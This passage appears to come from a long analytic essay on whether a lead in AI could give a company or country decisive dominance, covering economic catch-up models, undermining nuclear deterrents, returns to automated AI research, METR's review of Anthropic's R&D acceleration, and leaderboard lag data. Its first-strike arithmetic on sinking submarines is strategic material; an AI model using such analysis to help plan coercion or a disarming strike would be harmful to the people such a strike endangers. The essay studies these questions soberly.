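When Davidson posted the argument online, Kokotajlo objected that it exaggerated how readily technology spreads to rivals. People leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If one country's economy and technology were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, a rival's engineers would still need months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected secrets to become easier to keep once AIs did all the research, because no humans would hold the important knowledge, no human spy could join the staff, and stopping AIs from leaking would be much easier than stopping a whole industry of people.

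Davidson accepted that spying would decline but thought it had never been the main way followers copied leaders. Companies would still sell their products and publish enough to attract customers. He saw no reason why copying should speed up less than invention, because a copier starts with the same kind of AI and some extra clues. The two men then realised that they were imagining different followers. Davidson's followers had AI nearly as good as the leader's, or could buy access to the leader's AI. Kokotajlo's were either ordinary humans or had AI six months older than the leader's, which in the AI Futures Project's scenario can mean research about 100 times slower. Davidson estimated that the leader in that scenario would have the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, thinking four times as fast and much more intelligently. He agreed that followers might then copy too slowly to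 matter.

They also disagreed about what happens once software stops improving quickly. Davidson argued that followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and that if building robots and factories still took many years, they could catch up in industry as well. Kokotajlo agreed that this would follow if the industrial buildup came after the software progress, but he expected the two to overlap. By the time followers had comparable AI, the leader might already own more than half of the capital that mattered for further growth. He also expected the leader to use its months of advantage to look for ways to slow its rivals, and thought it would probably find some.

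Kokotajlo believed that even Israel could outgrow the world if it had superintelligence six months before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it. His first version of the scenario assumed that Israel had 5 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much. He withdrew that version because the United States would catch up quickly. A small leader would therefore need something to stop larger rivals from using their chips to catch up.

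Suppliers could also delay the leader. Davidson suggested that if the first company to reach superintelligence offered ASML poor terms, ASML might refuse, wait six months and deal with the second. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson replied that even with ASML's suppliers, the leader would need many months to replace machines that had taken years to accumulate. That delay is a serious obstacle if the lead is six months, but a minor one if the leader can stop everyone else from building superintelligence for years. Davidson considered the possibility of such prolonged sabotage Kokotajlo's best argument, but it makes the lead depend on force again, which the economic route was supposed to avoid.

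### A lead that pays for its own growth

Sytsma uses the model introduced earlier to examine when a leader pulls away even though the follower can learn from it. He defines a "decisive economic advantage" as one in which the leader's gains reinforce themselves so strongly that the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. The model tracks gaps between the two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it. On its own, each gap would usually shrink as the follower copied and invested, but the gaps can also widen one another.

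Suppose hardware is plentiful. Let *β* be how strongly wider use improves a country's AI, and *ρ* how strongly better AI increases its use. If the gaps in quality and use between leader and follower would shrink at yearly rates *d*₁ and *d*₂ on their own, they grow instead whenever *βρ* is larger than *d*₁*d*₂. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, and both gaps would shrink at 0.2 a year on their own. Even a brief head start grows, because 0.81 is larger than 0.04. In another, *β* is 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1 and the gaps would shrink at 0.25 a year. The follower catches up, because 0.005 is smaller than 0.0625.

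Scarce hardware slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres that the follower can't afford. Slow investment delays this process but doesn't stop it.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and drawing the other values from wide ranges. The follower's economy converged with the leader's in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how often the two economies converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46 per cent with a 3-month head start to 62 per cent with a 24-month one.

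These shares depend heavily on the values assumed for one term in the model, which determines whether a gap in AI quality shrinks or widens by itself. Sytsma drew the values evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. A positive value means that having better AI makes the leader's AI improve faster, so about 62 per cent of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 cases with a 100-fold gap, so the leader reached such a gap in nearly four-fifths of the runs that assumed an explosion and in about one in eighteen of the others. More than half of the runs without an explosion converged.

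Sytsma is therefore right that economic feedback can produce dominance without recursive self-improvement, but it rarely produced the extreme kind in his simulations. To choose his upper value of 0.50, he also assumed that automating research would make software progress four times as fast and that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra speed after others had copied what they could. Nobody has measured that fraction, and it is close to the point that Davidson and Kokotajlo dispute.

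Even with an explosion, the income gap took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold. That would give a follower time to respond, but in the model a late response helped mainly when there was no explosion. Sytsma tested a policy of restricting the leader's chips and slowing its expansion once its income reached five times the follower's. A medium-strength version prevented the 100-fold gap in 68 per cent of the cases without an explosion and in only 6 per cent of those with one. He does not claim that an economy 100 times as large could dominate its rival by force.

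### How long a lead must last against nuclear weapons

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised this problem with Davidson. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, he wrote, yet the United States cannot dominate either country. Both could threaten nuclear escalation over anything they cared about enough. Before nuclear weapons, a state with a much larger economy could usually build enough conventional forces to coerce a smaller one, but a state that can answer any attack with a devastating nuclear strike does not need to match its opponent's army.

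In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025, Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani discussed how AI might remove this ability to retaliate. They covered the two routes that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, finding all of a rival's weapons and building a complete missile defence, as well as a third, disabling the networks that carry launch orders. They consider each very difficult. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, they are quieter than the ocean around them, and a search would have to cover tens of millions of square miles. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

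The attacker therefore needs an extremely high success rate. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is only about 60 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of sinking them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent for each. It would also have to destroy missiles on land, which their crews can move at night, hide in tunnels or surround with decoys.

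Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a small lead is unlikely to be decisive. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Dominance may require something like level 30 against level 15, whereas advocates of a race seem to assume that at some level a one-level lead will be enough. On this view, a leader would need new kinds of weapons or far better strategic decisions to undermine a nuclear deterrent, and robotics may advance too slowly to produce enough weapons quickly. The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument is consistent with the arithmetic of a first strike.

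The attacker would also have to know that its chances were that good. No state can rehearse a first strike or a cyberattack on the actual target. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not risk the country on it. Rivals can cheaply add to the uncertainty with netting over roads, false vehicles and recordings of submarines. An AI could run millions of simulations, but they would include any wrong assumptions the leading state had made about its enemy.

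Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that decades of military research could fit into a few months. In his exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo calculated that if technology advanced 100 times as fast as now, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years. He asked what a small country's armed forces could do against a great power armed with weapons from 50 years earlier. In reply to Winter-Levy, Davidson conceded that his essay should have discussed nuclear deterrence, but he thought an economy so far ahead would probably find a way to defeat it eventually. Nobody can rule this out, since an AI might invent a way to find submarines that no one has yet imagined.

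The leader would have to do more than research in that time. A project that would take 30 years at today's pace would take three years at 10 times the speed and less than four months at 100 times. Building the result would take longer. If factories and robots doubled every year, as Davidson first estimated, a country could expand its industry by only about 40 per cent in six months. Covering the oceans with sensors or building a national missile defence could take several years. Rivals would see the construction and could use the time to build more launchers, threaten an attack or improve their own AI. Even if the leader stayed six months ahead, its rivals could prepare a response to each generation of equipment before the leader finished building it.

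A short lead would be most useful against a deterrent if the attack required little new equipment. Winter-Levy suggests that a country could suddenly become much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and that others might not notice. Attacks on the networks that carry launch orders would not need large factories either. But the leader would also have the least visible proof that these methods could succeed. It would still have to change its military plans and prepare thousands of steps without provoking its rival into firing first.

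Winter-Levy argues that the danger depends on whether AI advances faster than other states can protect their weapons. A fast takeoff could leave a deterrent vulnerable for a time before its owner responded. How long a lead must last therefore depends on how the leader uses it. A few months might be enough for an attack that relied on secret analysis and existing weapons, if research ran about 100 times as fast as now and the leader was willing to gamble. A leader that needed new defences and enough confidence to rely on them would probably have to stay ahead for years, during which its rivals could still retaliate.

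## Is AI speeding up its own development enough to run away?

Most of the routes to dominance in the previous section need research to run 10 to 100 times as fast as it does now. The closest outside measurement so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Whether a factor of two could grow to 100 depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

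People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a July 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to feedback that makes growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it only for an AI that designs its own successor without people, which Anthropic considers neither here yet nor inevitable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

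### What each doubling must return

In the simplest case, AI does all the research and the company has a fixed number of chips. If a discovery makes the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the research effort. The number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort is called the return to research. AI development runs away only if this return is greater than one.

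Small differences in the return greatly change how long progress takes. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months and researchers never duplicate one another's work. With a return of 1, every doubling takes four months, so ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take 40 months. With a return of 1.2, the same ten doublings take 25 months, and the next takes less than six weeks. With a return of 0.8, the ten take more than eight years, and the next takes nearly two years.

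Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine able to design better machines still might not cause the intelligence explosion Good expected, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers. Full automation would supply them, but progress would still slow if the return on research were below 1.

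### Estimates of the return

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, so developers need a third as much computing power each year to reach the same capability. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort has also tripled each year. The return is then ln 3/ln 3 = 1, exactly on the boundary.

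That figure would settle the question only if AI did all the research. At present AI mostly helps human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply the return by two more factors: how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient, and how much research effort rises when capability does. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

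By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would also have to roughly triple research productivity, a gain of about 15 per cent per point. Reports of how much faster AI makes engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point, so 7 points would not quite double productivity. The researchers conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

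The 9 per cent is a rough estimate from weak evidence. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic put the figure at about four times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also said its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the eightfold increase implies coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagree.

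The estimated growth in efficiency matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, some for only pretraining, the first large stage of training, and others for the whole process. The table shows the results of their calculation for each estimate, with their other assumptions unchanged. The last column is equivalent to Burtsev's *R*, with the boundary at 1.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point | Strength of the loop at 9 per cent per point |
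|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18 per cent | 0.5 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15 per cent | 0.6 |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 1.1 | 13 per cent | 0.7 |
| 10 times (whole process) | 2.1 | 7 per cent | 1.2 |

If efficiency really grows tenfold a year, the loop is strong enough to run away. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI announced in July that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold figure because they did not know how much laboratories spend on coding agents compared with staff and experiments. The calibration therefore suggests that the loop is fairly close to the boundary, but cannot reliably show which side the loop is on.

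### Scarce computing power

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers and no extra chips, most of them might be waiting for experiments to finish.

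How far this would slow the loop depends on how readily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose researchers and chips contribute equally at first, and a company then gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort almost doubles, and adding even more researchers could never take it past double. If it is 1, effort rises tenfold, and if it is 2, about 30-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, the shortage of chips stops a runaway almost at once.

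In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity by fitting two versions of their model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to get bigger as models do. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and trust the result, more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs and eases the chip shortage. If they must test it at nearly the size of the newest model, experiments need more computing power with each generation, and AI researchers would run short of chips sooner.

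Acceleration could also stop because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient but cannot improve the other. Training then needs 45 per cent less computing power, and further improvements to the first process can never bring the saving above 50 per cent. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting bursts of progress "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where people can easily check its results, as in making a finished model run faster, and least with designing new kinds of model.

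A company can use its growing income to buy more chips, but this takes longer than improving software, and shortages of electricity or capital could limit it. In their July note, Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that they found no overwhelming evidence for any of these obstacles and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

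The blogger thezvi quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was "closer to 1.3x or 3x". The range of 1.5 to 2.8 given in some press accounts is the 95 per cent confidence interval for a single measurement. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

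Bot Mutiny reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, its progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of about 1.7.

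Anthropic's researchers still mainly use AI as an assistant. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers describe "signs of life".

Staff gave far higher figures for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. The gap between 12 and 2 could mean that people overestimate the help they get, that other steps hold the company back, or both.

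METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing for training and experiments would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. This is important to the argument about scarce chips because outsiders have had no good data on these limits. However, METR's understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its assessment. Outsiders can't judge the assessment because Anthropic removed the details.

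Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. His reason is plausible, and it implies that rivals could use some of the same methods. The public has to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

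METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

A doubled rate of progress at one company is good evidence that the feedback exists, but not that the company's lead is permanent. At that rate, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace, far short of the decades that a decisive advantage might require.

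### What changed between August and November

Anthropic had published a lower estimate three months earlier, when it described a marked speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", in its August risk report. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgement than before, because its models were approaching the top scores on its most concrete tests.

The private version of Anthropic's risk report was less certain. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated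 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

New data also raised the estimate. According to thezvi, Anthropic's September documentation for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Infobae reports that the Haiku 5.5 documentation gave 1.7, and that METR reached 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. thezvi argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, which was still plausible from the public models alone.

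The August and November figures differ partly because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with Anthropic's past pace. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, it speeds up research by about 1.7 times, which is compatible with "not yet by a factor of 2". The two assessments therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest, although METR also thought the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI alone doubling the pace.

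The finding surprised many of the people who made it. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of part of the assessment, says that METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely. Progress depends heavily on growing computing power and has diminishing returns, so a large speed-up would probably need remarkable growth in something else. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project accepted the estimate of about two, though some disagreement remained.

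According to Cunningham and colleagues' paper, training computing has grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add about 10 points a year to the Epoch index, while a tripling of software efficiency adds about 7. If Anthropic's index behaves the same way and the company's computing grew no faster than before, progress 1.9 times as fast overall would require software improvements to come about three times as fast. If efficiency was already growing tenfold a year rather than threefold, they would have to come about two and a half times as fast.

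In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the risk was very low, but criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample and its wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that the model could not automate research. By November, METR had far better access and a more worrying result.

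### One step up or a continuing climb

A loop that is too weak to run away can still speed up progress considerably. If its strength is 0.6, as in the baseline calculation, a gain from extra staff or chips produces a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. A doubling of Anthropic's pace could therefore come from a loop that settles at a new, faster rate, or from the early part of a runaway. Only in a runaway would the pace keep rising after staff, chips and spending on AI agents had stopped growing faster than before.

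One year of data is too little to tell. METR thought it might be underestimating the acceleration because some growth rates had recently risen further, and because automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. It also thought it might be overestimating, since Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and other improvements in the company's research may explain more of the acceleration.

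Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* offers a less dramatic explanation for the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview. The model may have been larger and used more computing than the trend would predict, in which case progress could slow once computing returned to trend. Anthropic might also optimise its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. METR is confident that training computing did not cause the acceleration, which weakens the first explanation for the year as a whole. The second is harder to dismiss because the 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's own index, and its benchmarks were increasingly close to saturation.

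The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI research could speed up while progress elsewhere did not. In the system cards they cite for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom solved complex debugging problems. A lead in algorithms alone would be of limited use to a country that wanted better weapons or factories.

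### Two forecasts from the same evidence

In November 2026, Kokotajlo discussed the prospects with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent and Erdil at around 20.

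Erdil doubts that AI development will run away through software improvements alone. He considers the evidence too weak for high confidence and gives such a loop a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. In his scenario, a company has a fixed supply of chips and outside data, and its AI learns to use them so much better that progress continues for many orders of magnitude before fading. The company might make ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the normal pace and ten times METR's estimate for Anthropic.

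Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might come in 2028 or 2029. After that he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and AI's present weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly. thezvi judges that Anthropic's speed-up is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. thezvi also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

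These extrapolations make early automation more plausible, but the return to research determines what happens afterwards. If it is below 1, or if experiments need many more chips, a company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down. Kokotajlo's forecast requires both early automation and a high return that lasts through many doublings. METR's evidence supports early automation much more than it supports a lasting high return. Erdil's lower figure therefore seems to fit the public evidence better, though a 20 per cent chance of such an event within a few years is still very large.

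In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers readers who do not. One reader uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that well-defined coding tasks are a small part of the economy. But he thinks AI could become very good at AI research first because, as in mathematics, a computer can check many of the results. Those gains would then lead to better systems for everything else. He imagines as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

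Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in defining what to improve. An AI can raise a score only after somebody has turned a vague goal into a measure it cannot cheat and collected the data to go with it. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Others could be how quickly it masters a new video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He added that advances in learning methods usually spread to other tasks, as when the transformer, a design invented for translation, also worked well for generating images.

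Patel's argument about data relied on a study he funded that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, and Patel argues that AI could do this work without experts in other subjects. This answers part of Wu's objection. But the study covered public datasets for pretraining, so it provides little evidence about the later stages of training, where models learn to do jobs whose results are hard to check. Her objection remains a good reason to think that AI research could speed up well before AI becomes good at most other work.

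Kokotajlo and Erdil also gave different predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

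## Do leads in AI last?

A company that started a fast takeoff would keep its lead only if its rivals could not get the same advances soon afterwards. So far no developer has stayed ahead for long, although the United States as a whole has.

### Turnover at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The second-longest stay was just over three months, by OpenAI's o1, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, counted 17 changes of first place between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model in that period held first place for about seven weeks.

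GPT-4's year in the lead fits Christiano's view that large leads appear where rivals have not yet spent much. Since then, new models have taken the lead more often and by smaller margins. Some of these hardly count as changes of leader, because the new model came from the same company as the old one. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro and outscored it by 1.6 points. Other gains were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 0.7 points above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while the confidence interval for each model was more than ten points wide. Some of that error is common to both models, but a gap of 0.7 points is still close to a tie.

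The leading companies were about as close in the autumn of 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both at 169 in late October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Google's cheaper line, had scored 157 in early September, so a company with enough chips and staff could get close to the leaders again within weeks.

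Which company is first also depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index and set a record in mathematics when it was released. On software tasks, which are closer to what a self-improving system would need, it was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another composite index, by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But on the website Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503, as IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports. Those are Elo points, so a 24-point gap means that users would prefer Gemini's answer about 53 per cent of the time. Gemini would beat Kimi K3,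 the best-placed Chinese model at 22nd, only 56 per cent of the time.

### How far back the followers are

Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Many of the best Chinese models are "open-weight", so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI measured how far the best open models trail the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025.

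That method favours the followers, because Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag rises to six months. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Government testers have found similar lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures models' skill at cyberattacks. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. On the networks it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI trusts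 the network results less because it has fewer of them. It also did not tune the open models to perform their best. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025.

By October, Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart report that it scored 160 on a cybersecurity-only version of the Epoch index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, from April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

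| Estimate by | Followers compared with leaders | Skill | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | General | Since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | Open and closed models | Cyber | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
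| AISI | Open and closed models | Cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | General | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Open and closed models | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lags may be longer, because developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. Both showed the same trend, but the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a four-month lag would be closer to eight months. However, the private tests could overstate the gap if the testers ran open models through outside hosting companies that degraded their performance.

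### Models that only their owners can use

All these lags are measured between public releases, but companies use their best models in-house first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven.

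Holding models back before release distorts a comparison of release dates only when the two sides hold them back for different lengths of time. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for three months and Chinese companies for one, the lag in capability would be two months longer than the lag in releases. Comparisons among American companies can be distorted in the same way, and outsiders can't calculate by how much.

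The owner of a model can also get more out of it than a customer can. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, says AI companies run their models on something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. His figure is loose, but even if it is ten times too high, the companies would still be using about 1,000 times as much.

The record also comes from years in which people did most of the research. At the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues use, the Epoch index has risen by about 17 points a year, so a follower seven months behind has trailed by about 10 points. If the pace doubled for everyone, the same seven months would be a gap of about 20 points. A company early in a fast takeoff would also have more reason than companies do today to keep its best model private, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of leaders that "go quiet". Public rankings could then show a close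 race for months after the leader had pulled far ahead.

A seven-week turnover is therefore good evidence that today's leading companies can still be caught, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after the threshold. To judge that, we need to know how followers have been keeping up and whether those methods would still work.

### How advances reach rivals

ChinaTalk compares the followers to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding close behind another. It uses the term "drafting" for several ways followers benefit from the leader.

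The easiest way for followers to learn from the leader is to read what it publishes, including blog posts about promising techniques. An automated laboratory could stop publishing at once, since it would not need to attract human researchers. Companies already withhold a good deal, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping rivals go faster. But any company that sells a model reveals what is possible, which saves followers from spending on ideas that don't work.

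Followers also buy what the leader bought. Leading laboratories pay high prices for the newest datasets and "environments", which are practice tasks that automatically score a model. Suppliers often sell the same material months later to many more customers at far lower prices. ChinaTalk gives the hypothetical example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits a few months, pays a tenth of the price and gets the same training results. Followers would benefit less from these sales if a leading laboratory's AI could write its own practice tasks, because no supplier would have them to resell.

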